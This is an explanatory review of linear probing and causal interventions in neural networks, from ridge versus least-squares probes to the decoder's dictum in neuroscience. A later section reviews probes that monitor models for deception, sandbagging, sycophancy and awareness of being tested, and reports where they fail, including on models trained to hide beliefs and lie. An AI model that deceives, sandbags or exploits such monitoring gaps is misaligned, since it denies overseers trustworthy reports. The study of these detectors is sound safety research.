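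Testing on new data would have revealed the least-squares probe's failure in Llama, where its error rose sharply on new names, but not on Mess3. When Emneby and colleagues held out part of the Mess3 sequences, the least-squares probe's error on them was 0.00043, compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe. Held-out accuracy would therefore have favored the least-squares probe, even though it was the one that had virtually no effect when used to steer the network.

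Chance covariance can't be the explanation on Mess3, because the full dataset includes every sequence and so has no sampling error. A single direction there, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues leave open why this direction covaries with the beliefs. Rounding error is one possible cause, because layer normalization, the rescaling step just before this point, keeps one combination of coordinates constant except for rounding. Whatever the cause, the formula for w magnifies any covariance along a direction with so little variance.

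The ridge and DAS directions steered the same network well, so the network does use information about beliefs. The failure of the least-squares probe shows only that the network does not use this information along the direction that the probe found.

Directions that have no effect individually could still have one in combination. To test this, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS using only the directions with the largest least-squares weights. They used 100 directions in Llama, which accounted for 35% of the squared weight, and seven in the Mess3 network, which accounted for over 99.9%. DAS did not find a direction that affected the output in either network.

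Ridge regression also did more than pick the directions with the most variance. In Llama, the best ridge direction had only a small component along the activations' largest principal component, which had a variance of 25,570. As the penalty grew, the ridge direction first turned towards the DAS direction and then away from it. With a very strong penalty, it approaches the corrected pattern of Haufe and colleagues, so that pattern may not be the best direction for a swap in Llama.

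Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect in interventions. Their theory explains why least squares can fail but does not guarantee that ridge regression will succeed, and it covers continuous targets, whereas most probes predict classes. The evidence for ridge regression comes from one small transformer and one language model. Choosing the penalty this way also requires knowing what the output should be after an intervention, which is much harder to specify for many properties that researchers probe, such as sarcasm, than for a decade.

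### Other mismatches between reading and use

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what could be decoded from a vision transformer and what the network used. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, gives each patch a token, and adds a CLS token, from which it predicts the answer. Huang and Chang trained the network to count one to ten objects, then swapped whole activations between pairs of images with different counts.

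| Activation | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Token of an object present in both images | Count weakly decodable, swap changes the answer | Count over 90% decodable, swap has no effect |
| CLS token | Count over 90% decodable, swap has no effect | Count decodable, swap changes the answer |

The network's structure explains some of this. After the last attention layer, object tokens can't affect the answer, however much information they contain. In the middle layers, the CLS token can still receive information from the object tokens, and that information may override the swapped value. The probes for object tokens in the middle layers may also have underestimated the information there, because they had about 750 training images and 768 dimensions and could easily overfit.

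Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to give deceptive answers about whether statements were true or false. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped the model's answer on 18% of statements, so the direction affected behaviour.

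To find out which parts of the direction were responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how much a small change in each feature affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only about 12% of the features near the top of one list were also near the top of the other. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

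The difference is partly built in, because the probe-only group excludes the features to which the output is most sensitive. It was also smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Sensitivity alone predicted the effect poorly. The 16 most sensitive features flipped only 5.4% of answers, while another selection that also accounted for how active each feature was flipped 17.6%. A feature aligned with the probe matters little if it is rarely active, so the angle between two directions does not show how large an intervention's effect will be.

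Tiwari and colleagues also found that the features with the largest weights in a logistic probe depended heavily on its penalty. They compared the top 30 features with no penalty to the top 30 with the strongest penalty. Only 7% of all the distinct features listed were on both lists, although training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher. This suggests that the weights of logistic probes can be as hard to interpret as those of least-squares probes.

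Even if a direction matters, steering along it may not have the desired effect. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model away from such errors, and none reliably improved its accuracy on 1,273 questions. A software fault is an unlikely explanation, because the steering changed many answers and the same code could change how often the model refused requests.

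Removing the error direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference, so the model seems to need something along that direction to answer correctly. Liu suggests that the error signal overlaps with the computation that produces correct answers, but notes that the direction could instead be a necessary part of that computation. A small neural network trained to edit the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. The activations may therefore allow some correction, although a fixed direction was not enough to achieve it.

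### Can interventions mislead too?

Interventions can create an effect that the network would not normally produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

2h₂ + h₃

The first unit equals the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, and the third carries the input to the output. Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output, which is twice the second unit plus the third, becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The swap uses the difference in the first unit to change the second, which the network does not otherwise use.

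Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The task was to name the recipient at the end of a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. DAS found a direction in one MLP layer, and swapping activations along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average. Swapping the layer's whole activation instead increased that preference by 8%. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. The same check barely changed the effect of a direction in the residual stream, where earlier work had given reasons to expect one.

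In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to calling this an illusion. They regard the result in the MLP layer as a failure to find anything, because the swap there made the model choose the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues consider partial effects important because several parts of a model can contribute to the same answer.

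Wu and colleagues also apply the check to the third unit of the copying network, which carries the input. Dropping the part of its direction that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that the swap then gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this vector is shorter than length 1, and if it is rescaled to length 1, the swap gives 5 again. The same procedure also gives 5 for (1, 1, 0)/√2. The check therefore doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop DAS and write the reply, later co-authored the critique's published version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

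Comparing the swap with one of the whole activation is more informative. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if one splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up approximately to the effect of swapping the whole. In a linear network this is exact. In the copying network, the swap from 1 to 5 changes the output as follows:

| Direction swapped | Change in output |
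|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | +4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | +4 |
| Whole activation | +4 |

The first two effects normally cancel, but swapping only one of those directions stops them from cancelling. In general, swapping part of an activation can have a larger effect than swapping all of it only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In one small language model, swapping a direction that DAS had learned moved the output three times as far as swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to training objectives that reward ever larger effects. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole input instead, most of the excess disappeared.

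A swap can also produce an unnatural activation even if each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of activations that fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers, but it may also trigger computations that ordinary inputs never do. Grant and colleagues show that adding a penalty for unnatural activations to DAS training can reduce the problem.

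These objections mainly concern interventions that change the output, so they do little to weaken the finding that least-squares probes had almost no effect. They are more relevant to the success of DAS and ridge regression in the study by Emneby and colleagues, but DAS was trained there to match a specific output, so overshooting gave no advantage. The study fitted the ridge directions by decoding alone and used interventions only to choose the penalty. In Llama, the chosen ridge direction was still within 27 degrees of the DAS direction, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within three degrees of a right angle.

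## Is the probe reading the named property or something correlated with it?

A probe for one quantity can succeed by reading another that is correlated with it. By the covariance test, a linear readout only needs a direction in the activations that covaries with the target, and the fitting procedure does not favour the property the researcher meant to decode.

Suppose a network's activations contain a quantity z but not y. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation in the dataset is ρ. The best readout of y is then ρz, with an R² of ρ². A random split leaves the same correlation in both parts, so the readout does as well on the held-out inputs as on the others, however many there are. On new data where the correlation is ρ′, its R² is

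2ρρ′ − ρ²

Suppose a representation encodes z but not the named property y, and the two have a correlation of ρ = 0.95 in the dataset. A linear probe trained to predict y can reach an R² of 0.90 on held-out data by reading z. If the means and variances stay the same, the same probe's R² drops to 0.05 on data where the correlation is 0.5, and to −0.90 where y and z are uncorrelated. Shuffled labels and control tasks don't reveal that the probe is reading z instead of y, because the correlation in the dataset is real. Researchers have to test the probe on data where the correlation is weak or absent, or check how well a probe predicts y from z alone.

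### A latitude probe made of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark described how their own probes could be reading country membership rather than location. The activations might contain a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, along nearly perpendicular directions. A probe could then weight each country's direction by that country's latitude, and so assign every city the latitude of its country's centre. In that case the network would represent only country membership, and the probe would have learned the geography from the labels.

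To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out all the places in one country, fitted a probe to the rest, and scored it on the missing country. They measured a place's error as the fraction of other places whose predictions landed closer to its true position than its own prediction did, so guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the average error in Llama-2-70B from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out a century of historical figures made little difference, with errors of 0.115 and 0.119. The probes tended to put missing countries in the right relative position but not the right absolute one. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned the features, and noted that a hierarchy of membership features that cross borders could also explain it.

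"Language Models Represent Space and Time" describes linear probes that predict locations and dates from language models' activations. Probes fitted without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, still worked fairly well on that type, with an error of 0.147 compared with 0.113 when it was included. Nonlinear probes were barely better than linear ones, with an R² of 0.926 against 0.911. Some individual neurons had weights close to the probe's direction and tracked location or date, and fixing the value of one of them changed the decade that the model gave for a song, film or book. The paper concludes that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model" and only conjectures that they have a more comprehensive one.

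### The same analysis on word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tests how well such probes do when no network processes the names. The study uses static word vectors, an older type of word embedding computed from the words that occur near each word in a large collection of text. Barenholtz represents each name, sentence or story by the average of its words' vectors, which discards word order and context. Anything a probe recovers from these averages was therefore available from word associations alone. The result is a lower bound on the information in those associations, because one vector per word is a crude summary of how people use it.

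The study used 300-dimensional GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText vectors. Barenholtz fitted ridge regressions using the lists of places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, with the same split into fitting and test data. The comparison probes used activations from Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model trained on less text. The Llama probes came within 0.01 of the published R².

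Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish two people or places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which computes one for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. These entity vectors are also static, but each represents one particular place or person. They exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and the table covers only those places and figures.

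| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
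| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Word averages alone explain roughly half of the variance or more. On year of death, the difference between the entity vectors and Llama is within the margin of error. On coordinates, the entity vectors match Pythia's R², but their typical error is twice as large. Since R² is based on squared errors, Pythia must combine many fairly good predictions with some very bad ones.

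To see what a probe on word vectors could be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble those of place names further east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places to words such as "ucla" and "purdue", which name American universities. The similarity of a single word to the place names correlated with a coordinate at up to 0.45, even though none of these words refers to a longitude.

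Llama's advantage comes from its layers. A probe fitted to the model's input vectors, averaged over all the tokens in a name, had an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as with static word vectors.

### Within countries and across continents

A probe could get a high R² for places by reading only which country each place is in. Guessing the average position of each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the probes achieved. For year of death, knowing only the century would give an R² of 1.00 after rounding, because the historical figures span nearly 2,800 years.

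Barenholtz measured how well each probe orders items within a group by subtracting the group averages from both predictions and targets and correlating what remained. Within countries, the correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama, 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia, and 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, no correlation exceeded 0.14. Most of the language models' gain in R² thus came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

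Llama's activations contain more information about positions within countries than these correlations suggest. Only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, so a probe that minimizes total squared error gains little by fitting it. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that was linearly predictable from the country and fitted a new probe to the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The new probe's R² was almost zero, but it could not have exceeded about 0.04 once the differences between countries were removed. Also removing what the word vectors could predict lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. This is the study's best evidence that Llama has a finer map than averaged word vectors do, although richer word associations might also supply the extra detail.

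Barenholtz also left out each of five continents in turn. This is a harder test than leaving out single countries, because a probe can place a missing country by its similarity to its neighbours. For every representation, the probe predicted the missing coordinates less accurately than their average would have. Llama's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and GloVe's was −0.52 and −0.89. The language models did better when the test left out a continuous block of death years containing a fifth of the historical figures. Llama's R² was then 0.19 and Pythia's 0.11, compared with −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the entity vectors.

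The result for longitude is less damaging than it looks. Imagine a network that stores the exact position of every place on a globe, as three coordinates. For places spread evenly along the equator from 0° to 180° east, the best linear readout of the longitude θ from those coordinates is

90° − 73° × cos θ

with an R² of 0.99. For a place at 75° west it gives 71° east, which is wrong by 146 degrees. In the study, the median longitude errors for the Americas, when that continent was missing, were between 142 and 153 degrees. A network with a perfect globe could therefore fail this test, because longitude is an angle and the probe treats it as an ordinary number, as in the example of the days of the week. The same excuse does not work for latitude, which rises steadily along the globe's axis. With Europe missing, Llama's median error in latitude was still 34 degrees.

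### Pain and emotion

Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) found a direction in each of 25 language models that separates sentences about pain from matched sentences about fear, sadness and other things. Barenholtz repeated the analysis on the same sentences with averaged word vectors. The word vectors had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88 on held-out sentences, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models and 0.73 for the best keyword classifier. They were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of about 0.7 at best, whereas all 25 language models separated the two.

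Tagliabue and colleagues also reported that the pain direction was nearly perpendicular to the fear direction, which suggested that it captured something specific to pain. They later showed that this result depended on the comparison sentences. They had computed the pain direction by taking the average for pain and subtracting an average that included the fear sentences, which pushed the direction away from fear. When they used neutral sentences as the comparison for both directions, the average cosine between the two rose from 0.12 to 0.58. Word vectors gave almost the same pattern.

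For emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels an emotion that the text never names, then decoded the emotion from the model's activations. Their stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that an independent replication had generated with the same prompt. On topics not used for fitting, averaged word vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common one. Excluding an emotion's name and synonyms still leaves the words that usually surround them. A story about a desperate man can still mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left. Using the word vector of each emotion's name as the direction, without fitting to any stories, still identified the right emotion 28–33% of the time.

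The precautions in these studies did not rule out word associations as the explanation. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack world models or internal states. Their advantage could come from a richer record of word associations or from something else, and the comparison cannot fully separate the two. The entity vectors also have help that the language models lack, since each entity's identity is already settled and their training text is Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. The study tests language models with at most 7 billion parameters and does not cover results from steering models. Barenholtz recommends reporting every decoding result next to the result from static vectors for the same items, which takes little effort and would make it much easier to tell what a given R² adds.

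### Why word statistics contain coordinates

A theory published in 2026 explains why such simple vectors work at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur close together. Standard methods for computing word vectors in effect build a table with the entries

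Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

and use its leading eigenvectors, suitably scaled, as the coordinates of the word vectors. An entry is positive if two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict.

Karkada and colleagues then assume that, for words that lie on a common scale such as the time of year, Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between them. January would then be related to March in the same way as June is to August. If the words are evenly spaced around a cycle, the eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves. A word at position x, with x running from −1 to 1 around the cycle, has the vector

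(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

The first two coordinates trace a circle, which is the shape that researchers have found for months and days of the week. The position x itself is not among the coordinates, but a weighted sum can rebuild it from the sine waves:

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The best linear readout has an R² of 0.61 using only the slowest waves, 0.83 using three frequencies, and 0.94 using ten. Karkada and colleagues prove a general bound for such linear readouts, under which the unexplained share of the variance on a two-dimensional map shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of directions used. Because years do not wrap around, their waves have slightly different frequencies. Vectors computed from Wikipedia followed the predicted curves closely.

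The coordinates do not depend on the words for months or places occurring together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia table, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Enough of these words can fix each month's position on their own.

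This weakens the contrast between word associations and a map. If the way people write about places depends on how far apart they are, vectors fitted to that writing contain the layout of the places, and a probe can recover real geography from them. Barenholtz's result then means that a map can arise without a deep network, but leaves open whether a deep network does anything more with the map. Karkada and colleagues derived their theory for word vectors and found similar shapes in language models. The theory does not cover context, which lets a language model, unlike a static vector, distinguish the month "May" from other uses of the word.

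The theory predicts that word statistics alone can produce an axis that orders texts from early to late, but papers still treat decodable time and place as a sign of something more. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) defined such an axis from early and late example texts and used it to order other texts, such as presidential speeches. They present the result as another indication of coherent, grounded representations.

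### Probes for a model's conduct

Probes for deceit, bias or awareness of being tested have the same problem, often in a worse form. Researchers usually create the examples themselves, for instance by telling the model in the prompt to lie. The probe can then detect the instruction rather than the deceit.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) measures how much probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias depend on text that gives the behaviour away. When the researchers excluded the revealing tokens, such as system prompts or written reasoning, the probes' AUC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. This filtering is already standard practice in tests of monitors that read a model's output.

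The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the AUC for bias fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests to 0.58, and the AUC for sandbagging fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is close to chance. Training can also change how a model produces a behaviour, so the lack of explicit mentions may not account for the whole drop.

Probes for malicious requests also depend on words that give away the answer. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUC of such probes dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 once the most predictive words were removed, and takes this as evidence that the probes rely on surface features. They clearly do, but a probe with no useful information left would have an AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.10 means that the probe ranked the harmless request above the malicious one in more than 90% of pairs, so the edited texts still differed systematically.

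The format of a task is another common correlate. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to the activations of Qwen3-14B for three kinds of reasoning: deductive, inductive and abductive (finding the best explanation). They used 250 problems of each kind, taking each set from a different benchmark. The probes reached 100% accuracy, but each label matched exactly one benchmark, so no result on these data could show whether the probes had detected a kind of reasoning or recognized a benchmark.

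Sahoo and colleagues go further and conclude that the separation is entirely due to format. Their main evidence is that accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the level of guessing, after they removed everything in the activations that was linearly predictable from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. But benchmark and kind of reasoning are the same label here, so removing one removes the other, and accuracy would almost certainly have fallen whatever the activations contained. They acknowledge that this step may have removed genuine signal, and suggest leaving the benchmark out of it in future. They also steered the model along the direction between two kinds of reasoning and found no clear advantage over random directions, but this test used at most 15 problems.

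A better design varies the property and the format separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) did this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Such probes are usually trained to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. Devbunova added user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, for instance with four answer options, as well as opening lines from a test set of everyday dialogues. The table gives the share of prompts that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

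| Probe fitted to | Benchmark questions | Test dialogues | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was reading the format. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without changing their format, had almost no effect.

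Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the difference between testing and use, but that may overstate the result. The first line of an everyday dialogue contains little to indicate that it comes from a test, so a score of 100% suggests that the probe recognized the collection of dialogues. Its test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts. Separating the property from one correlate does not separate it from the others, and only prompts from a new source would show whether the probe had found the property.

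### Deception probes on new data

Researchers have tested deception probes on new sources of data more often than most other probes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research fitted probes to simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them on more realistic scenarios, such as a model concealing insider trading. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 1% of neutral chats, and reported that it caught at least 96% of the deceptive responses.

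Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated this work in *Did you lie?* and found an error in the code that set the threshold. With the error corrected, the share caught was 73.2%.

How well a probe transfers seems to depend on what the old and new examples share. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes five probes fitted to pairs of identical answers, one given under an honest instruction and the other under a deceptive one. Three had an AUC of 1.000 on examples of the same kind. The highest AUC was 0.992 on a new set where the instruction again distinguished honest from deceptive answers, but only 0.706 on role-playing scenarios, where the content of the answer makes it deceptive. These probes may have been reading the instruction more than the deceit. But the Apollo probe, on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, scored 0.964 on the same scenarios,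 so model size may matter too.

Other results are more encouraging. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) fits probes to short true and false statements about facts and tests them on ten sets of deceptive responses to much richer scenarios. The paper concludes that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. Their success on scenarios so different from the training statements makes it unlikely that they rely on shared topics or vocabulary. However, no single probe worked best for every kind of deception.

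In most of these tests, a prompt leads the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues also tested models trained to lie. A model trained to make a false statement might come to believe it, and then it isn't lying, so they trained 13 models to state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One of these models believes the user is a woman and uses feminine grammar when translating the user's sentences into French, but it denies knowing the user's gender.

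They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Their own probe reads the activation at the point where the model answers "did you lie?".

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

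The Apollo probe's AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold no longer separated them. Cooney and colleagues also prompted ordinary models to behave like the ones with a secret about the user's gender. The Apollo probe did badly on these too, so its failure probably has more to do with the kind of lie than with the training. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted versions, which suggests that the training caused its failure on the trained models.

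Probes for correct answers show a milder version of the same problem. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026), a linear probe on one layer picked the right answer to 68.6% of questions in a science benchmark, compared with 62.2% for a method that reads only how the activations change from layer to layer. On benchmarks not used for fitting, the probe's lead shrank to 0.9 points. The probe's activations also contained more information about the wording of the answers than the layer-to-layer changes did, which may explain part of its lead on the science benchmark.

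### When a correlate is good enough

Someone who only wants a warning may not care what the probe reads. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of several tools for finding bad behaviour, and it can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than lying specifically. Under the strong hope, a detector would support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that the model does not have a certain hidden goal. A probe that reads a correlate can satisfy the weak hope as long as the correlate keeps accompanying the behaviour wherever the probe is used.

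To distinguish the named property from its correlates, researchers have to test the probe on whole groups of examples that were not used to fit the probe, chosen to resemble the changes expected in use. For example, the probes in *I've Decided to Leak* (2025) predict, before a model writes anything, whether it will reveal its confidential instructions. Their AUC was at least 0.90 on new instructions and new kinds of attack. For someone who runs such a system, this reliability matters more than whether the probe has found an intention.

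Both the probe's ranking and its threshold have to transfer. If the threshold drifts, as it did with the trained liars, a probe with a respectable AUC can miss nearly all the deception. Even if the threshold holds, false alarms can outnumber true ones when deception is rare, so flagged cases may need a second check.

A monitor that relies on evidence in the text also needs to be compared with simply reading the text. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, a language model that read the written reasoning detected trained lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, better than any probe. The comparison favours the reader, because the lying models were selected for stating their beliefs in that reasoning. Probes are most valuable when the text doesn't reveal what they are meant to detect, but the evidence for them is weakest in those cases.

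The probe must also predict the event that matters to its user. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five language-model setups multi-step arithmetic problems, some with a wrong intermediate result already filled in. Probes distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUC above 0.98, even when all versions of a problem were held out. But among the corrupted problems, the probes were close to chance at predicting which ones would end in a wrong final answer. These probes would work well as an alarm for corrupted input. If corruption makes failure more common, they would also appear to predict failure well on a mixture of clean and corrupted problems, but they would be almost useless for deciding which corrupted problems need attention.

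## Is decodability evidence of representation?

Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that machine learning researchers often use "representation" as just another word for an activation. Philosophers and neuroscientists usually mean something stronger. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) take a representation to be an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. They examine what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence about what those patterns represent.

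Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum is widespread but false. One of their examples of its use is the 2005 monkey study by Hung and colleagues, who presented their classifiers as a way to characterize the information represented in a brain area but cautioned that the brain need not use the same coding scheme. Under the dictum, decodability is strong evidence, not proof, so a few misleading cases would not refute it, and the question is whether the reasoning behind it holds.

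### The reasoning behind the dictum

Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as follows:

1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart from patterns of activity, the patterns contain information about the conditions.
2. If neurons encode something for other neurons, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property in a form that the system can use.
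4. A linear classifier decodes activity in much the same way as neurons do.
5. So if a linear classifier can decode a property, the activity probably represents it.

Although every neural code is decodable, successful decoding does not establish that the decoded activity is a code. Whether linear decoding supports that conclusion depends on how closely a linear classifier resembles a neuron.

A linear classifier arguably resembles a neuron, because a neuron that receives enough of the pattern could compute roughly the same weighted sum. James DiCarlo and David Cox used this idea in 2007 to explain what the visual system does. The signals leaving the eye already contain all the visual information the brain will get, so later stages can only change its format. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the patterns for cats and dogs in the retina as hopelessly entangled. If a later area separates them,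 a single neuron could tell cats from dogs with a weighted sum and a threshold. Neuroscientists call information that can be read out this way explicit.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas conclude only that later neurons might use such information. A 2013 paper by Kriegeskorte and Kievit, quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, goes further and defines a property as explicitly represented if a linear combination of neural activities can read it out. That definition makes the dictum true for linear decoders, but only because "represented" no longer implies that anything uses the information.

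### Is a linear decoder a good model of a neuron?

*Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons to doubt that linear decoders resemble the way neurons read signals. Decoders often pool signals that no neuron receives together. For example, when a decoder uses electrical recordings from all over the head, only the researcher can read the combined signal. Real neurons also probably use a small share of the available signals and combine them nonlinearly.

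Ivanova and colleagues therefore call linearity a fairly arbitrary threshold. It is too strict if the brain can easily perform a nonlinear step, and too lenient if a weighted sum over thousands of signals can exploit patterns that no neuron could. They suggest measuring how complex a decoder is, for instance by its description length or the number of examples it needs, and treating information as more likely to be used if a simpler decoder can extract it. This would distinguish a sum over five neurons from a sum over five thousand, even though both are equally linear. But it would still only measure how easy the information is to use, and the brain may not use it.

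Ritchie and colleagues mainly object that linear classifiers are too lenient, or "informationally greedy", because they can extract information that the brain could not. Researchers already distrust nonlinear decoders for this reason.

Their main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, where neurons with similar preferred orientations form small columns. A brain scanner typically measures activity in blocks more than two millimetres across, which is too coarse to resolve the columns. Linear classifiers can nevertheless decode the orientation of a striped pattern from these scans. They may be using small differences between blocks, if some blocks contain more columns for one orientation than for others. But they may instead be using large-scale biases in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the pattern. So even in an area known to represent orientation, successful decoding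 need not rely on that representation.

Comparing decoding accuracy between brain areas can mislead. In one study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from the middle temporal area (MT). Yet most neurons in MT respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Failed decoding can also mislead. Classifiers applied to brain scans could not distinguish individual faces in parts of the monkey brain where recordings from single neurons clearly distinguish them.

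The strength of the evidence depends on how often decoding succeeds in areas that do not represent the property. Suppose that, before decoding, an area is as likely as not to represent the property, and that decoding succeeds in 95% of areas that do. If it also succeeds in 80% of areas that do not, a success raises the probability of representation only from 50% to 54%. If it succeeds in only 10% of them, the probability rises to 90%. Ritchie and colleagues give good reasons to think that false positives occur, but they do not estimate how common they are. Their examples are therefore better support for distrusting the dictum as a general rule than for claiming that decoding is never strong evidence.

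### The proposed repair

Ritchie and colleagues want to link decoding to behaviour, since behaviour depends on how the brain reads its own signals. A correlation between the two is a first step. In one experiment, people had to tell shapes apart while researchers decoded the shape's category from their visual system. Decoding from the lateral occipital cortex worked when people answered correctly but not when they answered wrongly. Decoding from earlier visual areas showed no such difference, which suggests that the answers did not depend directly on the information decoded there.

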